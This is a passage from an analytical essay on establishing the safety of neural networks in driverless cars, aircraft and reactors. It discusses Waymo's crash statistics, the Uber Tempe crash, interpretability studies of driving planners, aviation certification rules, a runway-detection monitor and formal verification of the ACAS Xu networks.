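Littlewood and Strigini found few good grounds for such strong beliefs. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of about 92 per cent. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and the formal description it applies to may not match the real product and its surroundings.

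In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on a different kind of prior belief, the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all, which they call the probability of perfection. Good engineering practice and careful analysis raise this probability, but they don't directly show that the program fails less than once in a given number of hours.

Prior confidence in a system can reduce the amount of testing it needs. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure before testing that a system has no fault that could cause a certain failure, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10 per cent. The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in a period as long as the test, because a fault that caused frequent failures would have shown up in the test and a very rare one adds little risk. Even then, about 39 million failure-free hours would bring the probability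 of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion. An assessor who started from complete ignorance would need a billion hours.

An explanation of a trained model could contribute to this kind of prior belief. If an analysis showed that braking depended on the traffic light and that no shortcut could override it, it would be reasonable to require fewer test miles at junctions. But the size of the reduction depends on the probability that the explanation is right, and nobody has a good basis for estimating that probability for a large network. Even a 90 per cent chance of being right would leave tens of millions of hours of testing.

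Engineers can also limit how much depends on the part they don't understand. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the right architecture lets any engineer calculate the risk of failure with a formula. A system can have two channels, one too complex to be free of faults and one simple enough that it might have none. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor sees a 1 per cent chance that the simple channel has any fault, multiplying the two gives an estimate of one in a million for the whole system failing on a demand. A neural network could be the complex channel without anyone having to explain it. This works only if something simple can bring the system to safety, which is difficult for a car in the middle of a busy junction.

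### Waymo's record

The best reply to this argument is Waymo's driving record. The company, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it hasn't published an account of what its models represent internally. It estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer involving serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 at the human rate, so whatever the models have learned about traffic lights seems to work.

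Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind the method. The federal road-safety regulator requires the crash reports, and other researchers can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS depended on Waymo for the mileage, and it couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't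 have to disclose their mileage.

These results settle the question of injuries fairly well for the streets where Waymo drives, compared with an average driver figure that includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says there isn't enough data on how far sober drivers travel to calculate a separate crash rate for them. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

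The data are still too limited to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. There has been at least one death. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and was struck by another car. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human statistics also include crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show a rate below the human rate of 1.09. It may reach that total soon, since Quartz (2026) gives just over 220 million miles at the end of March, which implies roughly 50 million more in the following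 three months. Even then, the national death rate would be a poor comparison for a taxi service on city streets.

Waymo had to put its cars on the road before it had this evidence, because driving them was the only way to gather it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the trade-off in releasing cars early. They might improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Gathering evidence this way suits taxis better than airliners, because a company can start with a few cars on slow streets, and a car crash usually kills far fewer people than an airliner crash. The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. If the same fault could affect every car in a fleet on the same day, years of good driving would give little warning of it.

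Before each software release, Waymo judges whether the new version is safe enough by using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It doesn't treat the crash record as proof that the new version is safe enough.

### A new release or a new city

Changing the software weakens any inference from its past record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles should restart at zero after each change. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to conventional code affects only one part of the program, but retraining a network can shift all of its weights. If Waymo's fleet keeps covering about 17 million miles a month, a new release that caused no serious injuries could be shown to match the human rate for them within a month. Showing the same for deaths would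 take about 16 months without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

Discarding all the miles driven by earlier releases would be too strict, because successive releases presumably have a lot in common. A Bayesian assessor could count those miles as prior evidence and discount them according to how much the software had changed. But Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software. Representation analysis might help, for example by checking whether the same features control braking before and after an update. Researchers would first have to show that such a comparison predicts how differently the two versions drive.

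A new city raises a similar problem, since a system's reliability depends on where people use it. Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles are encouraging on this point:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
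| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The human rate varies more than threefold between these areas, while Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86. IIHS, which counted all police-reportable crashes, found more variation. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Given good results in all five cities, the formula for development methods puts the chance of a good result in a sixth at 6/7. That is probably too low for another warm city with wide streets, and it may be too high for one with icy roads. A different kind of road can cause trouble even in a familiar city. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data listed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the crash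 record there had given no sign of the problem.

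## What has been learned from the inside of driving models?

Older self-driving software works in stages, and engineers can read what passes between them. A perception program finds and labels the objects around the car, a prediction program estimates where each one will go, and a planning program chooses a path. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can check whether perception reported an object that wasn't there. An end-to-end driving model replaces these stages with one network that maps sensor data to a planned path. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that engineers then lose the interfaces where they used to test each stage. They have to fix faults by collecting more data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

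### What investigators could read after the Tempe crash

Those interfaces proved useful in investigating a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct how it had classified her and the path it had predicted for her.

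| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
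| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and vehicles and bicycles as following their lanes, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

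The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software then waited a second before acting, and it was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop, since the car was about 46 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking.

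Having readable stages didn't prevent the crash. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, and the safety operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. But because investigators could see that the tracking history had been lost, Uber had a specific fault to correct. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified.

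If an end-to-end model had been driving, investigators might have had the sensor data and the planned paths, but no labels in between. With a copy of the model, they could have rerun the same data and recorded every activation, but that would have helped only if somebody could turn the activations into something as informative as the table. Two teams tried to do this in 2026, using research models.

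### An unused camera and a misplaced cue

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, iPad and GTRS, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations just before the scoring step, where the model has a separate list of activations for each candidate. This lets an analyst see which features counted for or against a particular path. In one scene, GTRS chose a path straight ahead, and a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against that path.

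The researchers also removed iPad's inputs one at a time. Removing the rear camera left the features unchanged, and they found no measurable gradient from the model's output back to that camera. They conclude that iPad didn't need the rear view to do well on its training data, and they suspect the same of other models trained on NAVSIM, the collection of recorded drives they used. This matters for safety because someone reading the car's specification would assume that the rear camera helps it notice traffic behind. An engineer could have found the problem without a sparse autoencoder, by blanking out the camera and checking whether the planned paths changed.

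The finding about GTRS depended more on looking inside the model. GTRS predicts separate scores for factors such as progress, collisions and compliance with traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard took a group of features that respond to a car ahead and used gradients to estimate their effect on each score. They then measured the strongest effects directly by replacing a feature's value with its average. The features influenced all the scores. An influence on the collision scores makes sense, and it was much stronger for candidate paths that would probably hit the car in front.

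One of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. In the recordings, a car close ahead often means a junction or traffic light is nearby, and Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that GTRS learned to use the car as a cue. This is some evidence that a real planner confuses red lights with queuing cars.

It isn't clear how dangerous the confusion is. The feature affects the score alongside whatever GTRS learns from the light itself, and the study didn't test the two separately, for example with a red light on an empty road. Its benchmark was unlikely to expose the problem, because GTRS already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. The finding is most useful as a reason to run that test and another with cars queued at a green light.

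How engineers design a model affects how easily they can trace such influences. GTRS's separate scores made this analysis possible, whereas iPad's scoring focuses on a single overall score. But GTRS's scores for obeying rules are high when there is no sign of a violation, so a scene with no traffic light gets the top score for compliance. Methods that look for strong activations work badly on such scores. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models predict violations directly, then convert the result into a score.

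### Better scores from three suppressed features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several of the model's scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. The researchers set all three to zero and measured the result on a benchmark that rewards progress and penalises faults such as collisions and leaving the road.

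| Version of GTRS | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.524 |
| With the chosen autoencoder inserted | 0.496 |
| The same, with three features suppressed | 0.593 |
| With a larger autoencoder, nothing suppressed | 0.552 |

The reported gain of 0.096 is relative to the version with the autoencoder, which does worse than the original. The gain over the original is 0.069. The larger autoencoder raised the score by 0.028 without any suppression, so passing the activations through an autoencoder can improve driving scores for reasons unrelated to removing a fault. A smaller one of the same design lowered the score to 0.418. Suppressing three randomly chosen features would have been a good control, but the paper doesn't report one.

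It also doesn't say what feature 177 represents, so the edit is closer to tuning than to correcting a mistake that somebody understands. The edited model seems to drive more cautiously. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972 and its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

### Route intent, red lights and braking

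Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University built a driving model that receives an image from a front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. The team trained an autoencoder with 384 features and grouped together features that tended to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting groups corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The team recovered the route instruction from each scene's most active group with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

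This is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction is one of the model's inputs. The autoencoder reads activations that start from the instruction and the past motion, to which the model then adds information from the image. Recovering the instruction is a reasonable check that the method works, but it doesn't show whether the model can interpret a road. The baseline is also high, since a program that always answered "straight" would have been right for roughly 78 to 89 per cent of the scenes. That range follows from the overall accuracy of 98.3 per cent and the accuracies of 99.8 per cent for straight scenes, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns.

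To measure the camera's contribution separately, the team ran 9,000 images through the model, pairing each with all three instructions and two versions of the past motion, one stopped and one cruising. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 per cent. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the past motion. Many of these combinations would be odd in real traffic, such as an instruction to turn left where there is no turning, so the proportions may differ on the road.

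Gagvani and colleagues also ran the model on edited images, with the other inputs unchanged. A language model that can read images proposed plausible changes to 1,000 scenes where it could, and an image generator made the edits. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red. In one example, the change to red strongly affected a few features, and the chosen path changed from driving on to stopping. An inspector could tell from the two paths alone that the light mattered in that scene. With the features, the inspector also gets a list of internal values that might carry the information about the light.

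Some edits went wrong. In one, the generator put a stop sign in an odd place and also deleted some parked cars, so nobody could tell which change the model had responded to. In another, it added a clearly visible stop sign, and the planned path became only slightly shorter. The researchers count this as a failure of their editing method, but it could just as well be a failure of the driving model, which would make it one of the most important results in the study.

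If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing it artificially should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this for the features that responded most to red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of interventions, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the change in the scene and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. They call the relationship moderate, but "weak" would be more accurate. One possible reason is that a red light changes many features at once and the model brakes only in response to the combination.

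A few features had much more reliable effects. Increasing feature 137 led to more braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Yet it belongs to the group for fast straight driving, so an inspector reading its label would have had little reason to connect it with braking. The researchers also compared what the car usually did when a feature was active with what it did when they increased the feature. The direction of the effect matched for 56.7 per cent of features for braking, but only 40.3 per cent for how sharply the path curved. In this model, knowing when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what increasing it will do.

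The autoencoder had limited practical value. The model often fails to pick the best of its own 50 paths. When the researchers ranked the paths by their distance from the one the human driver took, the model's choice came 16.7th on average. They then trained a small extra network, an adapter, to correct the predicted errors using the autoencoder's features. The average rank improved to 15.6, and the average distance from the human path fell by 3.44 per cent from 1.40 metres. An adapter that used the raw activations achieved 80 per cent of that gain, and one whose encoder started from random weights and trained directly on the task did slightly better than the raw activations. The features' advantage over the raw activations was therefore about one centimetre.

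### Why tests on recorded drives can mislead

All of these tests were open-loop, meaning the model's plans did not affect which images it received next. The model planned a path from images of a recorded drive, and a program scored the plan. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the car follows the plan, so the next image depends on where the car ends up.

Suppose a model steers ten centimetres too far to the left every second. In an open-loop test, each new image shows the car where the human driver had it, so the error always looks small. In a closed-loop test, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds, and its view of the road may be one that never appears in the training data.

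Gagvani and colleagues cite research showing that a model can also do well on open-loop tests using only the car's past motion, presumably because a braking car usually continues to brake. They tried to limit this shortcut in their design, but acknowledge that their results don't show how the features or the interventions behave in closed-loop driving. Motzkus and Bernhard describe NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark but later claim improved "closed-loop behavior", which their experiment can't establish. The more cautious version of GTRS might be safer in traffic, or it might hesitate so often that other cars hit it.

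Waymo's crash record comes from real driving, so it doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show which cues Waymo's models rely on. Neither of the 2026 studies changed a feature and then let the car keep driving, which would have combined the two kinds of evidence.

### What the new vehicle rules ask for

Regulators have so far concentrated on how manufacturers justify their safety claims. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, number 185, sets conditions for approving vehicles. The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation at the same time. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), had asked for public comments on a draft of the Global Technical Regulation,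 partly to decide how it might relate to future US rules.

Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, said that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to the forum's session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The technical regulation also requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley says the safety case has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they aren't satisfied.

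Neither the session reports nor the summary mentions evidence about what a model represents internally. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, calls the regulation "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Regulators have little reason to single out activations or features in rules meant to cover both staged software and end-to-end models. Carmakers can also voluntarily follow ISO/PAS 8800, the International Organization for Standardization's 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

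A manufacturer could still include representation analysis in its safety case. The GTRS result suggests that the analysis could help the manufacturer choose which road scenes to test, since one feature seemed to confuse cars with traffic lights. An authority would have less reason to accept a list of labelled features as evidence of safe braking, because such labels poorly predicted the effects of steering in the Purdue model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the forum's experts were still reviewing a document on how to interpret the new rules.

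The rules also cover data storage and monitoring in service, and according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, this should give public bodies much better access to data. For an end-to-end model, a record of speeds and planned paths would leave out the kind of information that explained the Tempe crash. Investigators would also need the sensor data from the last few seconds before a crash and an exact copy of the model that was driving, to rerun it and test which features affected the braking.

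## What would count as understanding a model in an aircraft?

The new rules for driverless cars let manufacturers choose most of their own evidence, but aviation authorities usually ask for a documented reason for every part of an aircraft's software. Engineers can't provide this for a neural network in the usual form, so they and regulators are looking for a substitute. The candidates include a tightly controlled training process, an analysis of what the network represents, and a mathematical proof about its outputs.

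### From a requirement to a line of code

Software for civil aircraft follows a standard called DO-178C. Developers write down what the software has to do, break this into more detailed requirements, and record which code carries out each one. Suppose the software has to warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the line that compares the height with 500 and read the tests for heights just above and below it. The reviewer can also look up which requirement any line of code serves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers check how the software behaves when equipment fails or sensors send bad data.

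Valentin and colleagues point out that DO-178C itself says testing can't show the absence of errors. Developers therefore also review the requirements, design and code, and measure how much of the code their tests have run. If no test has reached the branch that sounds the gear warning, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

That last check is useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Tracing fails too, because the network's behaviour depends on the values of its weights. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies activations by those weights like any other code, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.013 and not 0.014.

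The amount of evidence depends on the harm a failure could do, on a scale that runs from level A for catastrophic failures down to level D for minor ones. Size matters as well. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A in a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C in many small private ones. (EUROCAE is a European body that writes aviation standards.)

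### Checking the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute "learning assurance". Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. In 2021 the agency said this would open the AI black box "as much as practicable" (Aviation Today, 2021), a phrase that can be interpreted broadly.

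Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side descends from requirements to code, and the right side climbs through tests of each stage. A newer W shape adds a second V for data and training. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* traces the W to a joint project between EASA and the company Daedalean.

For a model that locates runways, the engineers would first define the conditions it has to handle and the accuracy it needs. They would collect and label images that cover those conditions, set some aside for testing, train the model on the rest and freeze its weights. They would then measure its accuracy on the test images, estimate how much worse it could do on other images, and check its response to small disturbances. The aircraft's computer is less powerful than the one used for training, so they would also have to show that converting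 the model to run on it hadn't degraded the model. They would test the model as part of the whole system only after these checks. Even if all of these steps go well, the model may still rely on a shortcut that works in both the training and test images.

EASA also asks for models to be explainable to the engineers and auditors who examine them and to the pilots who use them. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps as one possible technique for vision systems, though some heat maps hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. EASA doesn't require a complete explanation for approval, but it expects additional safety measures where nobody can get full insight into a model's logic.

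Valentin and colleagues find three targets for monitoring in EASA's 2024 guidance: the model's input, its output, and its "situation representation", meaning its internal picture of what is going on. Engineers already have ways to monitor the first two, such as checking that an image comes from the permitted conditions or comparing the outputs of several models. The third is harder to define. The objectives Valentin and colleagues cite for it belong to the guidance on human factors, which covers how people and AI systems work together. Treating the situation representation as a set of activations is a reasonable interpretation, but an applicant might satisfy EASA another way.

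### What the authorities have issued since 2025

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the rules set general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

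In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released further draft guidance, with comments due by 12 August. It covers advanced automation, in which the human may be elsewhere or absent, and reinforcement learning, the method used to train the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) described explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An applicant could provide this information without analysing the model's activations.

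EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They consulted on a draft in the summer of 2025. That August, they aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE later gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D, because the group couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also won't accept machine learning at levels A and B at first.

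The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a different objection. It thinks the draft standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Engineers can assess all six from the data and the model's outputs. The FAA is right that a good process doesn't guarantee a good model, but assessing these characteristics wouldn't necessarily show which cues the model relies on.

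The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, trained a small network to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is level D. Collins described the network, its intended conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complied with the rules. That seems proportionate for a function that only gives advice. But American and European guidance still doesn't cover the functions whose failure could bring down an airliner, where the case for looking inside a model is strongest.

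### Content and style in a runway model

Valentin and colleagues at Stanford tried to produce evidence about a model's situation representation for one such function. Their model estimates where the four corners of the runway are in an image taken during an approach. Another program can then calculate the aircraft's position from the corners and the runway's known dimensions. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

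The model divides the image into 256 square patches and computes 384 activations for each. A very small final stage, the output head, gives each patch *p* a score *s*<sub>p</sub> for each corner, using a weighted sum of the patch's activations. It then averages the patch centres *c*<sub>p</sub>, giving much more weight to patches with high scores:

position = Σ *α*<sub>p</sub>*c*<sub>p</sub>, with *α*<sub>p</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>p</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>q</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>q</sub></sup>.

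The team kept the head to about 1,500 weights so that nearly all the computation for finding the runway would have to happen in the patch activations, where they could study it.

They used dictionary learning to represent each patch's activations as a combination of at most eight of 512 features. The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images. Runways have much the same geometry in all four sources, but colours and textures differ. The team therefore measured how often each feature was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. A feature active in 10, 11, 9 and 10 per cent of patches gets a value of about 0.07, and one active in 34, 2, 2 and 2 per cent gets about 1.4. The team classed the half of the features with the lowest values as contentful and the other half as stylistic.

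The team then estimated how much the head relied on each feature by multiplying the feature's average activation by the strength of its connection to the head. Contentful features accounted for 81.7 per cent of the total. In a slightly curated selection of examples, contentful features responded to runway markings, edges of the tarmac and horizon lines, while stylistic features responded to textures and rendering faults.

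### How much the 81.7 per cent proves

The split is at the median, so half of the features count as contentful whatever the model has learned. Even if every feature tracked the style of the images, the less variable half would still count as contentful. The label also depends on how the four sources differ. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if all four had clear skies, features that respond to clear skies would count as contentful. Features that respond to a taxiway could also count as contentful if it usually runs beside the runway, though relying on the taxiway would be the kind of shortcut an inspector wants to find.

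A comparison within the study also counts against the measure. The main model started from a network trained on a large collection of other images. A second version, trained from random weights, did clearly worse.

| Model | Median error on test images (pixels) | Reliance on contentful features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already trained on other images | 1.9 | 81.7% |
| Trained from random weights | 3.2 | 79.8% |

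The difference in reliance is well within the variation between training runs, so it can't explain the difference in accuracy, as the researchers say. This is consistent with their proposal, because they present reliance on content as a minimum condition, which two models of different quality can both meet. But the condition is only useful if some bad models fail it. A good next experiment would be to train a model to depend on a known shortcut and see whether its measured reliance on content falls.

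Some of the 81.7 per cent could also come from features that have no effect on the head's answer, which depends only on the differences between the patches' scores. If a feature adds 2 to every score, all the weights *α*<sub>p</sub> stay the same and the estimated corner doesn't move. Such a feature could still have a high reliance value, because reliance is calculated from a feature's average strength and not from its effect on the answer. It would also count as contentful if it were equally common in all four sources. Removing features one at a time and measuring how far the corners move would settle whether the figure includes such features, and Valentin and colleagues list that test as future work.

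### A monitor for missing runways

In the second half of the study, a monitor uses the features to decide during flight whether to trust an estimate. It rejects an image by default, and each active feature on its list can only move it towards acceptance. With 34 of the 512 features on the list, 78 per cent of them contentful, the monitor reached an AUROC (called AUC in the pneumonia study) of 0.96. This means it scores a random image with a runway above a random image without one about 96 per cent of the time.

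In a cockpit, the monitor would be less useful than its AUROC of 0.96 suggests, because it has to judge single images against a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores for images with and without a runway followed bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between the two peaks would wrongly accept about 11 per cent of the images without a runway and wrongly reject about 11 per cent of those with one. A threshold strict enough to catch 99 per cent of the images without a runway would also reject about 44 per cent of those with one. The real scores may be distributed differently, and combining many images from one approach could help, but missing one in a hundred images without a runway is a long way from meeting aviation's billion-hour target.

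The test was also fairly easy. The team made the negative cases by cropping the original images so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. This imitates a real fault, because the system relies on an earlier program to crop the image around the runway, and that program could choose the wrong area. But many of the resulting images presumably show little that looks like a runway. The team didn't use them to test a runway half hidden by fog or a straight road that resembles one.

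Parallel runways are a particular concern because a model that picked the wrong one would still be using threshold markings and tarmac edges, so the monitor would probably accept its output. Airports with parallel runways supplied about 64 per cent of the data, and the researchers painted a small coloured square in the corner of those images to indicate which runway the model should find.

Valentin and colleagues see the monitor's main advantage as its ability to report which expected features are missing. That information would help an engineer investigating a rejected landing. Other detectors may flag an image as unusual without giving a reason. For detection alone, an ordinary linear probe is worth trying first, since probes did better than autoencoder features in Google DeepMind's comparison.

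### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the Stanford team, had earlier helped develop a way of checking networks without explaining them. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system's advice had been stored in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, and the networks imitated the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

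One property Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and approaching at high speed. Testing could sample a million such situations and still miss one where the network fails. They proved the property for every combination of inputs in that range, in all 42 networks on which they checked it.

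A tiny network shows how this is possible. Let its output be

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1),

and suppose the claim is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 10. If *x* is at most 1, the second neuron is off and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, both neurons are on and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Two cases cover infinitely many inputs, and nobody had to say what either neuron represents.

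With 300 neurons there could be 2<sup>300</sup> cases, a 91-digit number. The Reluplex program avoids most of them by leaving each neuron's on-or-off choice undecided until it has to be made. Unless it runs out of time, it produces a proof or a counterexample. For one property, it found a situation in which a network gave advice it shouldn't have. This disagreement with the original table had also appeared in simulations.

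Proof is therefore another way to get the predictions that an explanation is supposed to provide. For ACAS Xu, a program can prove what the network will do across a range of conditions, and a regulator can rely on the result without knowing what any feature means. Within that range, the proof is stronger evidence than a list of labelled features.

A proof about a neural network covers only the property someone specified. Proving that the network won't output "clear of conflict" doesn't show that the turn it outputs instead prevents a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. The proof assumes that the sensors measure distance correctly, and the onboard calculation may round numbers differently from the one in the proof.

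Network size is another obstacle, though a smaller one than in 2017, when some of the original proofs took many hours. An annual competition for verification programs has since used the ACAS Xu networks, and the best programs solve nearly all of these problems within the limit of about two minutes each. Researchers can now verify some properties of image networks with millions of weights, but usually only for tiny changes to a single image. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), a video series on the coming standard ED-324, includes an episode on the standard's use of formal methods.

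For the runway model, writing the property down is the harder problem. "The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away" limits one input number. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and nobody can state limits on them that include every picture of a runway and exclude every picture of a road. Engineers could prove that the estimated corners move by less than two pixels when no colour value changes by more than 1 per cent. The proof would not cover the same runway in haze, or show whether the model had found the right runway.

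The two approaches could each cover part of the problem. The runway model's head is simple enough to analyse by hand. For any image, if one patch's score is at least 10 higher than every other patch's, the formula above guarantees that the estimated corner lies within about 2.4 pixels of that patch's centre, both horizontally and vertically. It does not prove that the high-scoring patch contains the corner, which depends on what the activations represent.

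## What must be known about a model before it is used in a power plant?

Unlike an aircraft that is about to land, a nuclear reactor can usually shut down when a component misbehaves. Engineers can therefore add simpler equipment that stops the reactor if something goes wrong, which works even if nobody knows what the model has learned. How much they need to know about the model depends on whether this equipment would catch the model's mistakes in time.

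### What plants use in 2026

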